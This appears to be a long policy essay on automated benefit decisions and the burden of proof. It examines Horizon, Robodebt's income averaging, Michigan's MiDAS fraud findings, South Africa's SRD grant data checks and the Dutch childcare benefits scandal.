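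Powell thought a wrongful stop would usually do less harm here than in *Goldberg*, because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. Reports by doctors who had examined the worker left less room for disputes about honesty. The agency had also given Eldridge its tentative reasons and a chance to reply. The cost of paying people who turned out to be ineligible might "come out of the pockets of the deserving". But a worker waited more than a year between losing the benefit and getting a final decision after a hearing. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

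The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Depending on the method, the reversal rate at the hearing stage was 58.6 percent of appeals or 3.3 percent of all denials. Using the lower figure also means treating silence as an admission, because it counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly denied. Powell considered such statistics relevant but not decisive.

Neither judgment changed who had the burden of proof. Disabled workers had a "continuing burden" of showing their condition by medical evidence, so even if Eldridge had been given a hearing, he could still have lost his benefit because he lacked an X-ray.

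Powell's reasoning that a written procedure was enough relied on specialists who had personally examined the claimant and on a chance to answer before the money stopped. HMRC's first round of suspensions had neither. This weakens the argument an agency might make today that a data match is documentary evidence, like a medical report, and so needs only a written procedure.

### Payment pending appeal

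A simpler way to shift the interim loss is to keep paying anyone who appeals in time. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces a decision that shows how this works in CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

The claimant lived alone in San Diego County and worked part time at Target. The county put his wages at $728.11 a month. According to a data match in June 2020, he was also receiving $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month, which brought his income to $2,678.41. The ordinary limit for one person was $1,354, and a higher limit for some households was $2,082. On 30 June the county told him that his benefits would end on 31 July. On 6 July he asked for a hearing, and because he had appealed in time, the county kept paying him.

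At the hearing in September, he agreed that the figures were right but said someone had told him that unemployment benefit wouldn't count as income. The county won, and he had already acknowledged that he might have to repay the extra money if it did.

Anyone who is paid pending appeal and loses must therefore repay the money. This arrangement protects claimants who can prove they are right, but someone who is right and has lost the payslip risks a debt by appealing, and may decide it is safer to give up the benefit. The protection also depends on opening the letter and replying before the deadline, which is hardest for the people who most need the money.

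The county didn't have to verify the match independently because state policy treats such reports as "Verified Upon Receipt". A published rule, rather than a programmer's default, turned the match into a finding. The rule did no harm in this case because the match was correct.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built software that checks whether an agency's stated reason fits the regulations. It accepted the county's explanation, since income above the limit does make a person ineligible. It would have accepted the same explanation if the $900 had belonged to someone else, because it doesn't check the facts. A notice can therefore give a legally valid reason even when nobody has proved the fact behind it.

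### The presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to rely on a computer record to show first that the machine had been operating properly. The Law Commission, an official body that advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999.

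The change took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make up the shortfalls that appeared in Horizon's accounts. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people on the basis of Horizon data, usually for theft or false accounting.

The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the presumption required defendants to produce evidence that Horizon was faulty, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error logs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more disclosure before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

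In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It concluded that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

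The presumption was one of several causes. The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about, and many defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a worse charge. But a defendant who can't see the logs can't rebut the presumption, even if it is weak in theory.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the rule. It suggested leaving routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings out of any new test, so that trials would not need a software expert for every phone. The consultation closed that April without committing the government to a replacement. Restoring section 69 would probably achieve little, because a manager unaware of a system's bugs could honestly certify that it worked. A duty to disclose error logs and known faults would help defendants more. Benefit disputes seldom reach a criminal court, but an agency that accepts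 every data match makes much the same presumption without a judge to question it.

### Does access to the evidence matter?

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that telling people why a system decided against them is of little use if they can't check whether it was right. The study covers 168 legal disputes over automated decisions between 2012 and 2025, including the two 2019 civil judgments on Horizon. Thirty concern government benefits. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement records and earlier surveys, then coded how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded. Success meant a favourable judgment or regulatory finding, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

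Challengers who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93 percent), while those who obtained none won one of 11 (9 percent). That one win involved a mass lockout from unemployment benefits in California, which the state reversed under public and political pressure. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94 percent won whether they received a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

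The gap is very large, but Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly accounts for much of it and makes no causal claim. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable allegations and as absent if they could not, so the access measure partly reflects the strength of the case. One person did all the coding. One table lists 11 resolved cases without access and another lists 13, and some of the losses in that group involved Uber and Lyft drivers whose arbitration agreements kept them out of court. The study is better evidence that explanations are insufficient than that access would have changed who won.

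Stewart proposes that people should be able to submit altered versions of their own data to see whether the result changes. If an organisation hasn't kept the version of the system that made the decision, the presumption would favour the person, so the organisation would bear the consequences of the missing evidence. Such tests could be revealing for a risk score, but Pilbrow would have gained little from them because he needed only the travel record and a way to correct it.

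### Should claimants have to prove their case?

The best argument for putting the burden on claimants is that they know facts about their lives that the agency doesn't. A claimant knows whether she turned down a shift last week or whether a partner has moved in, and a benefits agency can find out only by asking her or watching her house. Fraud is also hard to detect because people who commit it hide the evidence. HMRC put fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0 percent of spending, according to the National Audit Office, but HMRC can only estimate the total because much of it is never discovered. If agencies always had to prove that somebody was ineligible, a person with an undeclared cash job could win by keeping no records.

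This is a good reason to make claimants answer questions, but a much weaker reason to make them lose when a document no longer exists, because they may know a fact without being able to prove it. Governments also hold a great deal of information about people's circumstances, and the agency can often obtain better wage or tax records than the claimant can.

Concealment needs a narrower rule. If a person has a bank statement and refuses to hand it over, an official may reasonably infer that it contains something damaging. That inference makes no sense if the bank has destroyed the statement or the letter asking for it went to an old address.

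The agency also chooses when to ask. In September, it can fairly expect Carol to say which day in June she started at the café and to look for her first payslip. If it waits six years, its delay may leave her with no records to find.

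## When a data match becomes a debt or a refusal: Robodebt, MiDAS and South Africa's relief grant

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the two differed, it asked recipients to explain what they had earned up to five years earlier, and billed them if they couldn't. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar comparison to accuse people of fraud, and South Africa uses data matches to refuse a grant to people who say they have almost no income. In all three places, officials let software treat a mismatch between two records as a finding.

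### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016 and kept producing averaged debts until November 2019. In the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes set out how it worked:

1. The Department of Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that each recipient's employers had reported for a financial year.
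2. A program compared that income with the earnings the recipient had declared while on benefit.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient asking for an explanation online.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period.
5. The program recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged earnings and treated any excess as an overpayment.
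6. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayment. It could also send debt collectors and seize tax refunds.

Even people who cooperated could end up with a debt. Some logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed both. Nobody had warned them that the program would spread the total over fortnights when they had not worked.

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is $700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned over $200.

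| | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first half | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | $700 | $300 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, second half | $700 | $700 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,200 |

The year's earnings of $26,000 come to $1,000 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights. That is $800 over the limit, so the program cuts the benefit by $400 and calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, and the worker would then owe $5,720 despite having declared everything correctly.

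Deanna Amato's debt arose in a similar way. She worked full time for the first six months of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit, but the department averaged her pay over all twelve months.

The size of the error depended on the employment dates the employer entered, which recipients did not control. If the employer in the example had entered the exact dates of the job, the program would have assigned $2,000 to each of the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to specify the financial year.

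Averaging could also understate what people owed. Suppose somebody is on benefit all year, earns $600 every other fortnight and declares none of it. Under the same rules, the true overpayment is $200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600. Averaging treats the earnings as $300 every fortnight, which gives an overpayment of only $1,300. Averaging was therefore a poor way to measure overpayments, except for people whose pay hardly changed.

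Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income. For the Royal Commission, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he reported that the share of earners whose income was stable over the financial year was below 3 percent on youth payments, around 5 percent on the main unemployment and student benefits, and between 5 and 10 percent on parenting payments. More than 80 percent of those whose income varied had periods when it was more than $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

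Whiteford's figures cover benefit recipients in general, not just the people Robodebt pursued, so they don't give the share of debts that were false. But they show, using data the department had all along, that the assumption behind the calculation was wrong for nearly everyone it could apply to.

### How the burden moved to recipients

Before Robodebt, the department used matches with tax records to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officials averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

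Under Robodebt, recipients had to obtain the pay details. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, and first heard about the debt from a debt collector.

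Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect many people not to reply. Even so, the program used averaging whenever no reply came. By 27 January 2017 it had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process. The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found no meaningful human intervention in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

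The scheme was also far larger than anything the department had tried before. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later budgets added five more years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. These figures include every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people had been overpaid, but nobody has established how many.

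### Why the debts were unlawful

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so someone who earned well in August can still get help if they have no income in March. To claim money back, the department had to be satisfied that the person was overpaid in particular fortnights, and dividing annual earnings by 26 could not show that. Joel Townsend, a Monash University lawyer, made the same point to the legal magazine LSJ and added that the scheme effectively shifted the burden of proof onto recipients.

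In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, rejected the government's best defence, which was that it used averaging only after giving people a chance to provide better information. Averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the dates the employer had declared. The government then settled a case that Amato had brought, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A person's failure to answer a letter did not establish a debt either, because the department had the burden of proof and still had no evidence of the person's income in any single fortnight.

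The 10 percent penalty had a separate flaw. It required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income, but officials seem to have assumed this whenever averaging produced a debt. Parliament could in principle have made averaging lawful, but only by changing the terms of benefits that people had received and spent years earlier. Holmes was certain that such a bill would have met opposition.

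### Why the warnings failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that legislation would be needed. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. Cabinet approved this version, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

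After newspapers reported many false debts in the summer of 2016–17, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The department supplied a new opinion in which an in-house lawyer, citing no statute or court decision, said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice and obtained the 2014 warning, but officials explained it away by claiming that they had since changed the process to let people correct the data, which had always been part of the plan. In the April 2017 report, the Ombudsman did not question whether the scheme was lawful, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that it was lawful.

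Appeals did no better. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them, and *LSJ* reports that one decision, on 8 March 2017, explicitly found the method unlawful. The department did what each decision required for the person who had appealed, usually by looking for other evidence. It did not challenge the decisions in a higher tribunal, and it kept using averaging against people who had not appealed. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no way to learn of them.

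In August 2018, the outside law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked for a final version. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

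Holmes concluded that officials had acted dishonestly to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so better software would not have been enough. But secrecy about the rules made the deception easier. The averaging rule fits in one sentence, and if a welfare lawyer had been able to read it in 2016, they would have needed little technical help to find the problem. Among its 57 recommendations, the Robodebt Royal Commission proposed that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and that the tribunal publish decisions with significant legal conclusions.

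### Michigan: from a discrepancy to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013. The state was short of money after the recession, and its auditor had found that the unemployment agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Carr describes this background in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

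MiDAS followed logic trees, a form of coded rules, and a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When the wages an employer had reported seemed inconsistent with a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the program could make a finding of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, according to a 2023 appeal court opinion published by FindLaw.

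The questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected the person. Once MiDAS found fraud, the agency stopped any current benefits and imposed a penalty of four times the overpayment. It then took money from wages and intercepted tax refunds, according to Midpage's summary of the allegations and background in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Someone accused of fraudulently taking $1,000 would owe that amount plus a $4,000 penalty.

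Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread income evenly, but over a quarter instead of a year, and this produced many false alarms. Suppose Carol had lived in Michigan, worked the first six weeks of a quarter at $700 a week and claimed benefit for the other seven. Her employer would report $4,200 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $323 a week, so she would appear to have been earning while she claimed.

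The agency then went further than Australia usually did by accusing people of fraud, which requires intent. Even if Carol had earned $323 in a week when she claimed, she might have misread the form or reported the money a week late. A missed deadline is very weak evidence that somebody lied. Many who missed it had long since stopped claiming, because the agency also ran MiDAS on six years of old claims, going back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

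### What the 93 percent figure measures

The often-cited 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from the state's first review, which covered fewer than half of the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that, of 53,633 cases flagged as fraud, the state had reviewed 22,427, all decided by the computer alone, and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent.

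A larger review ended in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) separates cases that the computer decided alone from those it referred to an investigator.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
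| Full review, computer then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency did not explain how the two reviews fit together. If all the cases in the first review are among the 40,195 in the second, then the state reversed about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only cases. That would explain the drop from 93 to 85 percent, and both figures could be correct. The 85 percent figure is the better guide to the computer-only decisions because it covers far more cases.

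The gap between 85 and 44 percent may not reflect the benefit of human review, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send to investigators, and those cases may have had stronger evidence from the start. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them as cases that included contact with the claimant, which may have mattered more than the involvement of staff as such. And 44 percent is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Even if an investigator had handled every one of those cases, nearly 10,000 people or households could have been falsely accused, though the number may be lower because the agency counted cases and one person could have several.

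None of the people in the full review had appealed. If Michigan had counted every unappealed finding as correct, which is how the lower error rate in *Mathews v. Eldridge* was calculated, it would have missed about 44,000 wrong findings.

Michigan stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, under a court-approved agreement in January 2017, the state also halted collection in each affected case until staff had reviewed and affirmed it and sent a new notice.

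### South Africa: refusal at application

Robodebt and MiDAS were mostly used against people who had already received money, whereas South Africa uses data matches to decide who gets paid. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 during the pandemic, pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults aged 18 to 59 with an income of no more than R624 a month. People wrongly refused the grant have no debt to dispute and may never learn which record led to the refusal.

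The South African Social Security Agency runs two automated checks on each application. It looks for the applicant in government databases that might indicate another source of money, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with banks how much the applicant received that month, and refuses the grant if the deposits exceed R624. When the two checks disagree, the agency follows the bank check.

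Both checks rely on an inference that is often wrong. People can stay on the unemployment insurance or student aid database after their payments end. A bank deposit may be a loan, a one-off gift or someone else's money. If a woman earns R400 a month washing clothes and her sister deposits R300 in her account for their mother's medicine, the check counts R700 as income. The agency then refuses her, though her own income is well under the limit.

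She could not easily correct this, because the online form had no place for extra documents and the regulations barred her from submitting new evidence on appeal. An appeal could do little more than repeat the original decision. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that lawyers for the groups challenging the system put the rejection rate for appeals at 99 percent. Under those rules, a high rejection rate is not evidence that the refusals were right.

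Estimates of the number of wrong refusals are rough. In a 2021 report, researchers at the University of Cape Town and officials at the National Treasury suggested that 35 percent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, were being wrongly refused the grant. They based this figure on the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and on how often people move in and out of work, without checking a sample of refused applications. The figure also predates the present rules.

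Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations took effect. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop in recipients to the new digital application process. The new process probably explains part of the drop, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded people however the agency checked them. The government raised the limit to R624 later in 2022, after another lawsuit.

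### What the High Court held, and the appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) declared both the database check and the bank check unconstitutional and invalid. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details on its databases up to date. The judge called this absurd, because the government owns the databases and has the duty to maintain them.

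The ruling also narrowed the definition of "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to regular payments that the person had a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the R300 for medicine would not count. The judge also struck down the ban on new evidence in appeals and the rule that people could apply only online.

The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant on this scale, and argued that a wider right of appeal could correct any mistakes. The judge agreed that a grant costing billions needs safeguards against fraud and waste, and let the agency keep asking applicants how they support themselves. But he found that the government had kept using checks it knew were inaccurate, because they held down the number of recipients. The agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument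 in its own reports. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*. That figure covers more than accurate checks, because the order also requires a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. If 4.5 million people are wrongly refused, paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year. That is still a lot for a government with large deficits, but the regulations already entitle those people to the money.

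The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028 while it works on a permanent replacement.

### The overpayments were often real

Supporters of data matching argue that it finds money people really do owe, and the evidence from Australia and Michigan supports this. Australia's older reviews used the same tax records as Robodebt, and Holmes thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money, by value, in the years they covered.

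Michigan upheld the fraud finding in about 30 percent of the 62,784 cases. The state's unemployment agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If that is right, at least about 65 percent of all the cases involved a real overpayment. This is the agency's own account, published when it had a strong incentive to minimize its mistakes, and it excludes the cases that people appealed. Even so, it is a good reason not to say that the people in all 44,000 reversed cases owed nothing.

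A real overpayment doesn't justify a false finding of fraud, however. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake owed $1,000, but Michigan demanded $5,000. The extra $4,000 was as much an error against the claimant as a debt that never existed. The agency could have used MiDAS to find overpayments and left decisions about penalties to staff.

The case for data matching is weakest in South Africa. The 2021 report suggested that almost all the refusals at the time might have been wrong. If so, the checks saved money mainly by excluding people who qualified.

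Cost is the main reason governments don't investigate every match. At 20,000 files a year, the Australian department would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 discrepancies. Robodebt was expected to deliver most of a $1.7 billion saving because it skipped the slow work of finding out what people had earned and when. The forecast also relied on the assumption that the remaining discrepancies would yield plenty of money, although officers had already picked out the most promising files. The scheme fell far short of its target, partly because the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with people who disputed their debts.

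### One change to each system

The three systems went wrong at slightly different points, so the same repair would not work equally well for all of them.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | South Africa's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software inferred | The same pay every fortnight | Deliberate fraud | Income, from an old record or any deposit |
| What silence meant | The averaged figure stood | The person had committed fraud | Nothing, since nobody asked about the match before refusing |
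| Most useful single change | No debt without evidence of pay in each fortnight | No fraud finding without evidence of intent | No refusal until the applicant has had a chance to explain the match |

For Robodebt, the change would have meant following existing law. Officers could still have written to people about discrepancies and, if someone didn't reply, asked the employer for pay records, as they used to. If no records survived, the department would not have raised a debt. It would have collected much less, but only money that people owed.

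Requiring staff to approve each case would have been a weaker remedy in Michigan than an evidence rule, because the state later reversed many findings even where an investigator had been involved. An evidence rule would have required evidence of intent, such as a statement the person knew was false, whether software or an investigator made the finding. To catch every false overpayment, the agency would also have needed weekly wage data.

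In South Africa, the government preferred to fix the problem by improving the appeal process. The judge thought applicants would wait too long between application and appeal, which is surely right for somebody living on less than R624 a month. If the agency deferred its decision, it would first ask the applicant about the deposit or database entry. Some applicants would lie about a deposit and get R370 a month they weren't due. Staff would also have to read very many answers, though the agency could reduce that number by no longer using databases it knows to be out of date.

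## Risk scores and full repayment in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk score helped choose which childcare claims officials would check, and a harsh reading of the law turned small paperwork errors into debts of thousands of euros. Officials accused the parents of fraud, and they suspected many of the families only because of the childcare agency they used. Popular accounts often merge the risk score with the harsh reading of the law and say that an algorithm made the accusations.

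### How the childcare allowance worked

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays this allowance in advance and, after the year ends, works out how much each family was due. Parents pay the rest of the bill, known as the personal contribution. Those on the lowest incomes get the largest allowances, so they have the most to repay if something goes wrong.

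Small faults were common because the scheme had many conditions. A contract with a childminder had to state the hourly price, the hours per year and how long the arrangement would last. The parent, the childminder and the agency had to sign it, and sign again if the price changed. Parents also had to show that they had paid the full cost around the time the care took place. Some agencies advertised "free" childcare, and parents who believed them broke the rules without knowing it.

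According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the computer system was so inadequate that until 2011 the tax authority could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office handling so many payments had to process them mechanically.

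### What the risk model decided

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The government promised more checks before payment, and the tax authority used a *risk classification model* to choose the applications. The process had four steps:

1. The model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators.
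2. It gave the application a score for the risk that something in it was wrong.
3. Staff checked the selected applications by hand and could ask the parents for more documents.
4. Staff decided whether the parents were entitled to the allowance and whether they had to repay any of it.

The model scored the risk of *inaccuracy*, which is much broader than fraud. A parent who struggled with Dutch forms might deserve a high score without having been dishonest. The model did not establish that a document was missing or that a parent had lied, and it did not set the size of any debt.

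Selection could still harm parents. The inquiry describes longer waits for payment, while Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected. Staff could not see which information had produced a score, according to Amnesty, so they could not tell a parent what had looked suspicious.

One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this practice was improper and discriminatory, and that it had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Even if foreign applicants had made mistakes more often, say 6 percent of them compared with 4 percent of Dutch applicants, the indicator would also have raised the scores of the 94 percent of foreign applicants who made none.

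The regulator also objected that the tax authority kept data on dual nationality it no longer needed and used nationality to look for organised fraud. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the tax authority has admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The citizenship indicator probably doesn't explain the extra scrutiny, because someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport is a Dutch citizen. Removing the indicator from the model would therefore have left some of the discrimination in place.

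### Suspecting whole groups of parents

In the summer of 2013 the tax authority also set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud. If the team suspected a childcare agency, officials could stop the allowance of every parent who used it, sometimes mid-year and without warning, before investigating any of them individually.

Senior officials knew this would catch innocent people. Their notes from 2015 refer to a dilemma in which 80 percent of a group were in the wrong and 20 percent were not. The inquiry found no figures to support that ratio. Even if the ratio had been right, stopping everyone's allowance would have made sense only if wrongly stopping an allowance was less than four times as bad as wrongly paying one.

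In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators and prosecutors found no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency, but officials kept treating the roughly 300 families who used it as suspects. They searched several years of each family's records for faults, did not clearly explain what they wanted and gave parents no chance to correct mistakes. An official advisory committee later called this institutional bias.

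The tax authority had a financial reason to look for faults. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to take back as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

### Repaying a year's allowance over €100

If officials found a fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the personal contribution, they usually set the allowance for the whole year at zero. Critics called this the all-or-nothing approach. The money had already gone to the childminder, so parents had to repay the allowance from other funds.

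Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, gave the inquiry an example of a milder rule. Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parent pays the remaining €1,000 but can prove only €900 of it.

| How officials calculate the debt | Parent repays |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | €10,000 |
| Cut the allowance by the unproved share of the contribution (10 percent), as Marseille suggested | €1,000 |
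| Reclaim only the missing contribution, as tax officials proposed in 2014 | €100 |
| Pay the allowance in proportion to the costs proved (€10,900 out of €11,000) | €91 |

The last method is close to the one the government adopted in December 2019. Under the old approach, the same parent owed about 110 times as much.

No statute explicitly required full repayment. In 2009 the tax authority asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, about parents who had paid no contribution. The State Advocate advised a lower allowance and an individual assessment, but also described the authority's stricter reading as arguable. The authority chose the stricter reading and defended it in court. It then applied the same reading to administrative errors, and the Council of State upheld that too, allowing only tiny differences, such as those from rounding.

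The Council's judgments made the practice very hard to change. Ministers heard that the law left them no choice, although nobody gave them a concrete proposal to amend it. The tax officials' 2014 proposal failed because officials at the social affairs ministry did not want to change the rules.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It held that the law allowed a partial allowance, and that the harm a decision does to a family must not be disproportionate to the decision's purpose. The Council cited the serious consequences for parents, which the National Ombudsman and others had documented. Marseille thought the Council should have admitted that its earlier reading of the childcare law was wrong, though he accepted that a separate clause on recovery looked strict. Sjoerd Zijlstra, the professor who reviewed the case law for the inquiry, doubted that the Council would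 have changed its position sooner even if the tax authority had asked for a milder reading.

### The label that barred payment plans

People who owed money to the benefits office could normally ask for a personal payment plan based on what they could afford. After two years they no longer had to make payments, although the office could still deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax rebates for another three years. A parent with a €10,000 debt who could spare €50 a month would pay €1,200 directly over the two years.

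Parents whom officials judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence could not get such a plan. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €417 a month for the same debt. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The judgment could also exclude them from debt counselling.

Officials applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A common reason was that a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended. When the government later checked a random sample, it concluded that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where officials had not recorded a proper reason or had not told the parent what it was, so it does not mean that 94 percent of these people were blameless. Such a serious accusation needs clear evidence, a recorded reason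 and an explanation to the parent, and very few cases had all three.

The size of the debt also affected who came under suspicion. The authority considered intent or gross negligence only for debts above a threshold, which was €1,500 until 2016 and €10,000 per year afterwards. A parent who owed €91 would have been far below either threshold, but a demand for the whole year's allowance could put the same parent above it. In February 2016 an internal memo proposed clearing 7,000 requests for payment plans by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance as intentional or grossly negligent, without any check. The inquiry could not establish whether officials carried out the proposal.

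### How much of the harm came from the model?

The 2020 inquiry blamed people and institutions, finding that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. It gave the risk model only a few paragraphs, but its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so the short treatment is not evidence that the model did little damage.

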